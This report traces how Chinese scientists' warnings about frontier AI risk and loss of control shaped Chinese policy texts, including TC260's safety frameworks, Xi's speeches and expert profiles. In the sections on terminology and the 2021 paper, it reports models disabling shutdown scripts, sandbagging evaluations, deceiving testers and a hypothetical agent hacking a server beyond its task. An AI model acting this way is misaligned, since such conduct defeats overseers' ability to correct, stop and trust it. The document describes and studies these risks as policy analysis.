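# How Chinese scientists' warnings about frontier AI and loss of control entered official policy documents

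## What do "frontier risk" and "loss of control" mean in Chinese policy texts?

Since about 2020, a small group of senior Chinese scientists and policy scholars has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes or escape human control. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu; Xue Lan, a technology-policy scholar; and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Related language has since appeared in Communist Party and Chinese state documents, from a Central Committee decision in July 2024 to a technical framework in September 2026. On the day the framework came out, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers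 at the American developer Anthropic were warning about.

Officials do most of their drafting in private, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the scientists caused. The published wording is the strongest evidence available. To interpret it, readers need to know that several key Chinese terms have broader meanings than their usual English translations, and which documents have authority.

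### Frontier risk, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT was frontier AI when OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, but it no longer is. Frontier risk is the large-scale harm that such models could cause, whether through misuse by people or through the models' own behaviour.

Weapons are the usual example of misuse. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published three editions of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024 (1.0), 2025 (2.0) and 2026 (3.0). In Framework 2.0, the committee warned that models' broad training data includes the basic theory of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and of missiles. If such a model also has a tool for looking things up as it answers, the committee reasoned, it could help an extremist design and make a weapon.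 Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, reproduces the passage in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

Loss of control (失控, shikong) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives a very small-scale example from industry reports, in which a few models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Framework 2.0 had already described an extreme case, in which a future system copies itself, acquires outside resources and competes with humanity for control.

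The Chinese word for "loss of control" is looser than the English technical term. Li found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and proposed that it means either that the system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or that people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. An ordinary malfunction would meet the first condition. Li also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise or plan the group's operations as well as to fund or equip it, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. A company could have overall control of an AI system without effective control. If it builds an agent and sets its task, it plausibly has overall control, but it lacks effective control if the agent breaks into a server that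 nobody told it to touch.

Usage is just as broad. Li also lists the weapons scenario as a kind of shikong, although in that case dangerous knowledge escapes control and the machine may be doing exactly what its user asks. In Framework 3.0, TC260 applies the word to a single robot going wrong in settings such as automated warehouses. The word shikong in an official sentence is therefore weak evidence on its own that the drafters had a runaway superintelligence in mind.

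TC260 also has no chapter headed "frontier risk". It sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its application, or as "secondary" effects on society and the environment. The first group includes the shutdown example, the second includes AI agents that start cyberattacks on their own, and the third includes escape from human control. Frontier risks therefore appear in all three groups. The nearest Chinese phrase in the document is probably "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), which appears once, in the opening principles.

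### Safety or security?

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the word can refer to extreme risks from AI, the protection of models against hackers, or the policing of politically sensitive content.

The ambiguity matters most in one clause of the Third Plenum decision, a reform programme the Central Committee adopted in July 2024. The clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, means "establish a system for supervising AI anquan". If anquan means "safety", officials would be checking whether AI endangers the public. If it means "security", they could just as easily be keeping intruders out of Chinese models or foreign components out of Chinese data centres. The party's own translators chose "safety", rendering the clause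 as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version also uses "safety", and neighbouring items in the decision, such as food and drug safety and disaster relief, support that choice. But the whole passage falls under national security, so "security" remains a possible reading.

Translators render anquan inconsistently elsewhere. Chinese developers must complete a self-assessment with anquan in its name. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) called it a "security self-assessment", while Kwan Yee Ng called it a safety self-assessment in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. The official English version of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) has "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable"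 in another. TC260 puts "Safety" in the English title of Framework 3.0, and its list of AI's "inherent safety risks" includes the danger that other countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software, which few English speakers would call a safety problem.

Party leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), an older slogan that is also ambiguous. "Controllable" does not specify who has control. If it is the Chinese state, then controllable AI is technology that officials can steer and no foreign supplier can switch off. The word means roughly that in zizhu kekong (自主可控), "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for domestic chips and software. A model could be fully controllable in this sense and still ignore its operator's command to stop. Judging from context, Sheehan thought that leaders using the slogan had meant national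 security and sovereign control over AI, and had given little thought to the technical safety of the systems.

A second phrase, that AI should be "always under human control", is much harder to read that way because it names humans as the ones who control AI. An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) used it in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, and Xi used it in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and again in the July 2026 speech. The slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" has since moved closer to this meaning. The state news agency Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), uses the slogan alongside warnings about AI slipping out of control and harming human welfare, but also alongside biased algorithms and abuse of data. The slogan therefore still covers much more than frontier risk.

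### Content security

Most of what China has required of AI companies has instead been aimed at "content security", the official term for keeping what AI systems produce or spread within the party's limits on political speech. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan identified this as the core motive for the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI models.

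This concern led to three sets of binding rules. The first, in December 2021, covered the algorithms that decide what users see in a news or video feed. Sheehan traced it to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose automated feeds had weakened the party's hold on public discussion. The rules required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust lists of trending topics. They also created a registry for algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in November 2022, and rules on generative AI in 2023. Control of information is central to all three, though they also contain other provisions, such as protections for delivery workers scheduled by algorithms.

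Content security differs from frontier risk. A chatbot that mocked a party leader would breach content security without endangering anyone's life. If a chatbot refused every political question but talked a user through making a nerve agent, it would pass a test of political content and fail any serious test for frontier risk.

The machinery could serve both purposes, however. Ng argued that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add that test to the self-assessment developers already complete. An early sign of this came in February 2024, when TC260 issued a technical document on how to do the assessments and advised developers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. It gave no concrete tests for any of them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read Framework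 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards and saw in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

### Which documents count, and who writes them

A Chinese policy text with more political authority does not necessarily have more legal force. A Central Committee decision directs the entire party and state, but companies cannot be fined for breaching it. A CAC regulation has far less political authority but can stop a product from launching. The table lists the kinds of text from most to least politically authoritative.

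| Kind of text | Example | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Sets direction for party and state; not a law |
| Leader's speech, or readout (the official news report of a closed meeting) | Xi's July 2026 speech; readout of the April 2025 Politburo study session | Shows the leadership's priorities; no direct legal force |
| State Council plan | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Instructs ministries and local governments |
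| Ministry regulation | CAC rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binds companies |
| Technical standard | TC260 standards | Often voluntary, but can show companies how to comply with a regulation |
| Non-binding framework | Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | None, though standards may follow from it |
| Expert report | CAICT's annual AI safety study | None |

Ng placed plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Lower-ranking documents tend to repeat phrases from plenums and the top leader. In July 2026 Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and two months later TC260 put the same sentence almost word for word into Framework 3.0. Higher-ranking documents can also take up wording from lower-ranking ones. The line about human control in Xi's 2023 initiative echoed norms that MOST's expert committee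 had written two years earlier, a text with almost no formal authority. A document ranked low in the table can therefore still be important for tracing where an idea came from.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China still has no dedicated national AI law. Such a law, passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, would outrank any ministry regulation. Officials have promised to speed up work on one. Zhou (周, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, quoted Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission as saying so the day before and promising safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. For now, the broadest statutory basis is the Cybersecurity Law, which was amended to cover AI.

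Five bodies recur in these texts, and Sheehan's guide to the bureaucracy is the main source for how they divide the work:

- The CAC writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI.
- TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, drafts the technical standards behind those rules and publishes the Frameworks.
- MOST advises the top leadership on science and funds major projects. Its role in domestic AI regulation is now largely indirect.
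- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in industry and co-signs CAC rules. It also does testing and standards work through institutes such as CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership apparently gave it that job after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works.

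### The main texts, 2021 to 2026

- September 2021: MOST's expert committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI.
- December 2021: the CAC and three other bodies issued the rules on recommendation algorithms.
- November 2022: the CAC and two ministries issued the rules on deep synthesis.
- July 2023: the CAC and other bodies issued the final rules on generative AI, which were much less restrictive than the April draft.
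- October 2023: Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- February 2024: TC260 issued its technical document on self-assessments for generative AI.
- July 2024: the Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum decision.
- September 2024: the standards committee released TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), written to implement Xi's initiative.
- April 2025: the Politburo held a study session on AI, and state media published the readout.
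- August 2025: the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy, which CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) takes as its starting point.
- September 2025: TC260 released Framework 2.0. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reported that research organisations and leading companies had helped to draft it.
- October 2025: the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI.
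- July 2026: Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- September 2026: TC260 released Framework 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that helped to write it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC.

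## Who gave the warnings, and what did they say?

Party and state documents rarely name the people whose ideas went into them. The scientists and scholars who warned about frontier AI risk spoke under their own names, in conference talks, articles and interviews, so their views are easier to identify. They disagree about what to fear, how soon it could happen and whether to slow AI down.

Chinese experts seldom contradict the party line and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, so their public remarks need careful reading. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese views of AI, argues that they still have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. Most of the remarks it collects come from speeches and articles in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress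 foreigners. Some experts may simply want to look far-sighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it in detail.

### Andrew Yao

Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. He spent thirty years at leading American universities before returning to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. There he created the "Yao Class", a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan called him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and thought his word carried significant weight in policy circles. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website lists him as dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of two research institutes.

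Yao began to raise safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. On 4 July 2024 he gave a keynote on research directions in AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering. According to the organiser's account, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), he grouped the dangers of advanced models into information, physical and biological risks, and added existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival. His examples were more ordinary problems, such as large models' tendency to memorise private data, and he said research on protecting users was still at an early stage. The press picked up these remarks. Sun's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (2024) led with them and gave the larger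 danger only a line, in which Yao quoted Alan Turing as saying that it is impossible to predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power.

Yao pointed to "provably safe AGI" as a remedy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Its designers would specify mathematically what it must never do, and then prove that it cannot do it. Cryptographers, among whom Yao made part of his name, already do something somewhat similar when they prove, as they often can, that breaking a code would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be intractable. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large AI model, and it is far from clear how to define "harm to people" precisely enough to prove anything about it. Yao presented the idea as a theoretical framework that still needed basic research. He also wanted faster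 work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on ways to evaluate it.

In June 2025 Yao was blunter, warning that large models would start to deceive people once they were intelligent enough. He also said that existential risks needed attention. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and has an interest in choosing striking quotations. Deception matters a great deal for Yao's programme because, without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, and a model that can deceive its testers can pass them.

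A month later, he told Yicai Global that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, though he gave no year, and that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, came without theoretical guarantees (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). That October he joined Chinese and foreign signatories of an open letter calling for a pause on superintelligence, Digitimes reported. A pause goes well beyond the research agenda he had set out in Shanghai.

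### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang was president of Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His move to a university probably helps him influence officials. Sheehan observed that academics staff most of the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less willing and less able than American ones to shape debates on AI policy.

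Zhang set out his own proposals on 5 July 2024, the day after Yao's keynote, at a forum on frontier AI safety within the same conference. The host's record, by Concordia AI (2024), gives four concerns: loss of control, misuse, the problems of "embodied" AI, and existential risk from AGI. Embodied AI means AI that runs a robot or another machine, where a bad output becomes a bad movement. Zhang proposed five measures:

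- a tiered system of governance
- methods for identifying content that AI has generated
- 10% of AI research and development effort for safety
- clear red lines for developing and using AI
- stronger channels of communication between countries

Zhang's 10% figure was modest by his colleagues' standards. The legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one-third at Zhang's forum, and Yao and Xue Lan had recommended the same share of company budgets in a 2023 paper they wrote with foreign scientists. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the same conference that only 1% of the world's resources went to alignment or safety, so Zhang was still asking for roughly a tenfold increase. These figures don't all refer to the same spending, so the comparison is rough. Zhang, a former company president, may have chosen a figure he thought firms could accept.

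Zhang did not say in that talk when loss of control might happen. In April 2026, he and Yao signed a statement in London about a more immediate danger. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the warning: if current trends continue, non-state groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. This is a danger of misuse, but joint statements involve compromise, so the statement is weak evidence that Zhang now ranks misuse above loss of control.

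### Xue Lan

Xue studies public policy and does not build AI systems. Of the four, he has the clearest advisory role in government. He chairs the MOST expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He is also dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua.

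The policy scholar argued at the July 2024 forum that AI governance was falling behind AI development, and that geopolitical competition and the speed of the technology were widening the gap. He wanted more money for safety research, "agile" governance that adjusts as the technology changes, self-regulation by industry, and more cooperation between technical experts in different countries.

Two years later, at the end of July 2026, the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, published an interview with Xue, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated into English. Xue sorted AI's risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and "systemic" risk, meaning AI's impact on different parts of society. He called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had both begun to emerge, while systemic risk was only starting to appear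 because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. Zhou had used almost the same three categories in 2024, so Xue's ranking of them in the party's main newspaper is more notable than the categories themselves.

Xue also said that humans might lose control of AI if it began to improve itself continuously and carried out the whole process without human engineers. Nobody could then know how capable it would become, and he said that people must avoid reaching that stage. He did not estimate how close it was. He mentioned that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause, but when the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he talked about self-improvement and did not say yes or no. He was firmer that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and that people must never delegate value judgements to them.

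It is hard to say how much Xue had changed his mind. The 2023 paper he co-wrote with foreign scientists had already raised the possibility of human extinction, so the fear was several years old. The interview came out about two weeks after Xi had called in Shanghai for measures to prevent loss of control, and in it Xue praised Xi's vision and foresight on AI. He may have been taking the opportunity to argue for something he had long believed, or he may have been explaining the leadership's position.

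### Zeng Yi

Zeng has talked about extinction more openly than anyone else in the group. He directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) also identifies him as a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. He, Yao and Xue are among the leaders of CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

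In a July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, Zeng said that AI carried a risk of causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said the long-term risk existed because people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. By superintelligence he meant AI far beyond human ability. Earlier that year he had signed both an open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

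Zeng expanded on the idea in a March 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes. He said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and that many people believed it would compete with humans for resources. The ant comparison helps explain how a superintelligence could harm humans out of indifference, but it does not show that one would compete with them for resources. Zeng attributed that claim to "many people" and did not defend it himself.

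Zeng has proposed both diplomatic and philosophical remedies. At the July 2024 forum he supported red lines, noted the difficulty posed by AI systems that evolve by themselves, and called for a central AI office at the UN. He also proposed "harmonious symbiosis", a society in which humans and AI adapt to each other. The idea addresses his worry about what would motivate a more intelligent being to care about people, but as he presented it there, it was an ideal with no engineering method. By April 2026 he was describing the problem more narrowly. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. This is easier to defend than a forecast of extinction because it concerns what researchers can do now.

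### The 2021 paper and its "default" catastrophe

The most complete Chinese version of the argument behind these warnings is older than most of them. It appeared in June 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. Its best-known author is Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory and a dean at Peking University. Gao sits on several high-level science advisory bodies, and Sheehan noted in 2024 that he was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. (Zheng Nanning led another in April 2025.)

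Liu, Zhang and five colleagues, including Gao and the Peking University professor Huang Tiejun, wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) for the Chinese Academy of Engineering's policy journal. One of the academy's advisory projects, on AI anquan and "independent and controllable" development, funded the work, but the article is about machines that nobody controls, not dependence on foreign suppliers.

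The argument runs as follows:

1. People build a first agent and lay down the principles by which it will develop. At this point they can control it.
2. The agent finds better rules for its own development than people could. Each version is better at producing the next, and through this recursive self-improvement the system leaves human understanding far behind.
3. Once AI surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness, nobody can tell whether it will go on obeying. A system that was obedient while weak may stop once it is strong. The authors take the name for this, the "treacherous turn", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
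4. Early testing cannot settle the question, because such a system can adapt its behaviour to its situation. Good conduct in a test is then poor evidence of good conduct later.
5. If an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". People therefore have to prepare before it starts.

Several of these steps are assumptions. The paper assumes that self-improvement keeps compounding, and supports this with little more than the statement that AGI's powers of computation and analysis are "theoretically limitless". Self-improvement might instead slow down as each further gain becomes harder to find or the system runs short of chips and data.

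The paper's appeal to consciousness is weaker still. It uses consciousness to explain disobedience, but concedes that it is an open question whether AI can have anything like human consciousness. Logogram complains that the word means a humanlike ability to learn efficiently in one passage and whatever lets a machine evade control in another. The argument may not need consciousness, since a system without it could still do great damage if it competently pursued the wrong goal.

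The largest jump in the argument is from "may" to "inevitably". In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues call it a "reasonable assumption" that a superintelligence may betray humanity, but in the conclusion they treat catastrophe as the default. Bostrom argues in his book that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so conflict with people could arise without malice. Liu and colleagues cite the book repeatedly but do not explain this argument, which would help to fill the gap. Readers who don't already know it have to take the stronger claim on trust.

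Later evidence has best supported the claim that tests can mislead. TC260's Framework 3.0 now refers to industry reports of models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, a practice known as sandbagging. These reports do not show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

The authors recommend models that people can interpret, explicit limits on what a system may do, and outside monitoring that can interrupt it. They also call for technical standards, international cooperation and, above all, building in human values before the system becomes too strong to correct. They are less sure how to build in those values. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the best, a feasible method, but then say that reproducing human values would require simulating an entire brain. They also recommend both a "controlled intelligence explosion" and an AGI that serves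 people passively without learning on its own initiative, which seem hard to combine in one system.

### How far other experts agree

The 2021 paper cited conflicting views in its introduction. It cited Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, as saying that existing methods were flawed and true AI was still very far off. It also cited the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua, who held that scientists should not actively pursue AGI at all, and Huang, who held the opposite view, that humanity could not stay satisfied with weak AI.

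Gao does not seem to have thought the danger was close. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, by Sheehan's account, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. In his talk at the frontier safety forum, Gao went through a wide range of AGI risks and recommended much the same remedies as in 2021. This is consistent with the paper, which described what would happen if an intelligence explosion came but did not predict when. The timing still matters for policy, because an official who thinks AGI is decades away can reasonably fund research without regulating today's companies.

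Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. From 2015 to 2024 his forecasts for AGI stayed at around 2045, but his view of what to do has changed more. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but by mid-2025 he was saying that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. He has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, though his academy has not produced much safety research. He is more hopeful than Zeng. In 2015 he looked forward to humanity merging into the development of a "superbrain", though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil.

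Zhou proposes a "45-degree law", under which capability and safety should advance together, as a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph of one against the other. The slogan is clear, but it gives no common unit for the two axes, so the graph alone can't show whether a particular model is above or below the line. Zhou has more practical work to support his views than most, since Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Logogram assesses his programme to make AI safe by design less favourably, and finds that the programme's main model, SafeWork-R1, was trained by a process not obviously different from the usual one.

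Zhang Bo worries more about AI that works badly. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to steer, the broad sense of shikong. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and pointed to deepfake fraud instead. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He wants legal penalties and public scrutiny to deal with misuse, and thorough evaluation and supervision from research through to use to deal with accidents. He has a commercial interest as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

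Some Chinese experts doubt that catastrophic risk should come first. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the same UN advisory body as Zeng, told the July 2024 forum that governance should separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She described China as a "leading follower" whose rules also have to help the technology grow. Others distrust the language of frontier risk, though they may not think AI is harmless. Zeng insisted in September 2024 that preventing AI risk was not a contest for international influence. A year later, Tsinghua CISS published an essay arguing that it had become one. According to the essay, states can compete to define the greatest AI risk because nobody can prove which it is, and American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" is part of that competition. This does not refute Yao or Zeng, because a danger can be both real and politically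 useful.

It is unclear how common each view is. Concordia AI's yearly review, *AI Safety in China* (2025), covers only experts who voiced concern about frontier risks, and notes that others hold different views. By its count, 15 of 107 forums (14%) at the World AI Conference dealt with safety or governance in 2024, up from 10 of 133 (8%) in 2023.

### Who fears what, and by when

| Expert | Main danger | Expected timing | What the expert wants |
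|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Models that deceive people; existential risk from AGI | AGI sooner than expected (2025), no year given | Provably safe AGI, better alignment and evaluation; a pause on superintelligence (2025) |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Loss of control, misuse, embodied AI, existential risk | No date for loss of control; serious cyberattacks possible within a year (joint statement, April 2026) | 10% of R&D for safety, red lines, tiered governance, labelled AI content, international channels |
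| Xue Lan | Loss of control, especially through self-improvement | Already beginning to emerge (2026) | Ultimate human control, agile governance, more safety research, international cooperation |
| Zeng Yi | Extinction through a superintelligence with no reason to protect people | Risk in both the short and long term; a solution may take decades | Red lines, a UN office for AI, "harmonious symbiosis"; signed the 2023 pause letter |
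| Gao Wen | An intelligence explosion that ends in catastrophe by default | Distant (2024) | Interpretable models, control of AI's values, standards, international cooperation |
| Huang Tiejun | Machines that outperform people at everything; slower, hidden social harm | AGI around 2045 | Stronger defences, with spending to match development; signed the 2023 pause letter |
| Zhou Bowen | Misuse, systemic risk and loss of control as AI nears "SuperAI" | No date given | Safety and capability advancing at the same rate |
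| Zhang Bo | Unreliable AI now; conscious superintelligence later | Unreliability already present (2022); no date for superintelligence | Legal penalties for misuse, evaluation and supervision throughout, global standards |

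## How does a scientist's advice reach an official text?

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng cannot issue rules. Their influence depends on officials who want advice, and on the committees, institutes and conferences through which officials collect it. A few of these routes can be traced through public records, but for most the only public evidence is the finished text, sometimes with a line about how the drafters prepared it.

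### Why professors have more say than executives

Academics hold most of the seats on the government's advisory bodies, partly because regulators need their expertise. The CAC knows a great deal about controlling online content but has fewer people who understand the technical and legal details of AI. Sheehan reports that when CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, the officials seemed to understand so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it.

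Companies have that expertise too, but their leaders have had reason to keep quiet. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that his news app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily* rebutted him the same month. By April 2018 the CAC had ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks, and Zhang had publicly apologised. In late 2020 the authorities cancelled Ant Group's share offering after a defiant speech by its founder, Jack Ma. Other executives probably concluded that speaking out was risky.

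Companies have more success with quieter methods. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the term "deep synthesis" back to a May 2020 report by Tencent's in-house think tank, which argued that "deepfake" was unscientific and stigmatised a useful technology. State media had never used the term before the report, but in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan could not find out whether Tencent's lobbyists had pushed for the term or officials had picked it up themselves. The report may have backfired, because the regulators adopted Tencent's broad definition along with the name, and the regulation therefore covered far more than face-swapping.

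Scholars are unusually free to argue about AI because the questions are new and technical, and few ministries or state firms have entrenched interests in the answers. But officials still set limits. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces Chinese policy on AI ethics to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies that government actors "actively cultivated and led". Officials therefore choose many of the experts they listen to, and the advice that reaches an official text may be what they already wanted to hear.

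### From an idea to a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT gives officials a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology then shape how they understand it and rule out some answers. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company researchers argue over solutions. Finally, party and state agencies turn some of the proposals into official text. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

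For the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, Sheehan reconstructed the last stage in more detail:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus takes the lead and consults outsiders through informal conversations, workshops and commissioned reports. It may hear from more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some only comment, while others draft passages, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group".
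2. The bureau circulates its draft within the CAC and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from companies, experts and the public.
4. A revised version goes round the ministries again. Some of them co-sign the final text, and they may add demands of their own. The market regulator, for example, probably supplied a clause on unfair competition in the algorithm rules.

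Outsiders can compare the published draft with the final text and guess which bureau led the work from the address given for public comments. They seldom learn who wrote a particular clause unless a scholar says publicly that they helped.

The best-documented case of scholarship reaching a binding rule concerns food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article, which drew on years of research by labour sociologists including Sun Ping and Zheng Guanghai, caused an outcry. The following July the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms, and in August the CAC published draft rules with a clause protecting these workers. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the clause. Their testimony makes this a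 much stronger case than "deep synthesis", where the only evidence is a shared term and a sequence of dates.

Sheehan based his model on rules about news feeds and synthetic media. In 2023 he saw no sign that Xi was managing AI regulation closely: state media did not credit Xi with directing it, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his interventions elsewhere. Xi himself has since spoken about losing control of AI, so the model's second layer may matter more for policy on frontier risk than it did for the earlier rules.

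### Expert committees and advisory posts

MOST's expert committee on AI governance has been the most visible route for scholars concerned with AI itself. The office that carries out China's 2017 AI development plan set up the committee to study legal, ethical and social questions. Its main task in 2019 was to write a set of Governance Principles. It said it had invited suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and consulted other parties. It said it prepared the 2021 Ethical Norms through research on particular topics, a period of concentrated drafting and another round of consultation. Outsiders can read these brief descriptions and the finished texts, but not the drafts or any objections from members.

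The norms were very soft law. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the document named no means of enforcement and no punishments. Some of the language gained more official backing in April 2026, when ten government departments issued a trial guideline on ethics reviews of AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers are to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, which correspond to three of the six headings in the 2021 norms. MOST had led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, but Sheehan notes that the industry ministry took over when officials wrote the reviews into a final regulation in 2025.

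Much less is on record about advisers to the State Council, since private advice rarely becomes public. Xue is an outside adviser there, but that does not show which of his suggestions officials accepted. The closest to a documented case is the creation of CnAISDA. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need its own AI safety institute to be considered for a new international network. Some leading Chinese technical and policy experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. Agencies spent the late summer and autumn debating the proposal and competing for control of it, and eventually settled on an association of existing organisations.

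Sheehan does not name the people who lobbied. Yao and Xue may have been among them, since they lead the association, but this is only an inference. Sheehan also heard privately that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, which answers to the State Council. He could not tell whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members.

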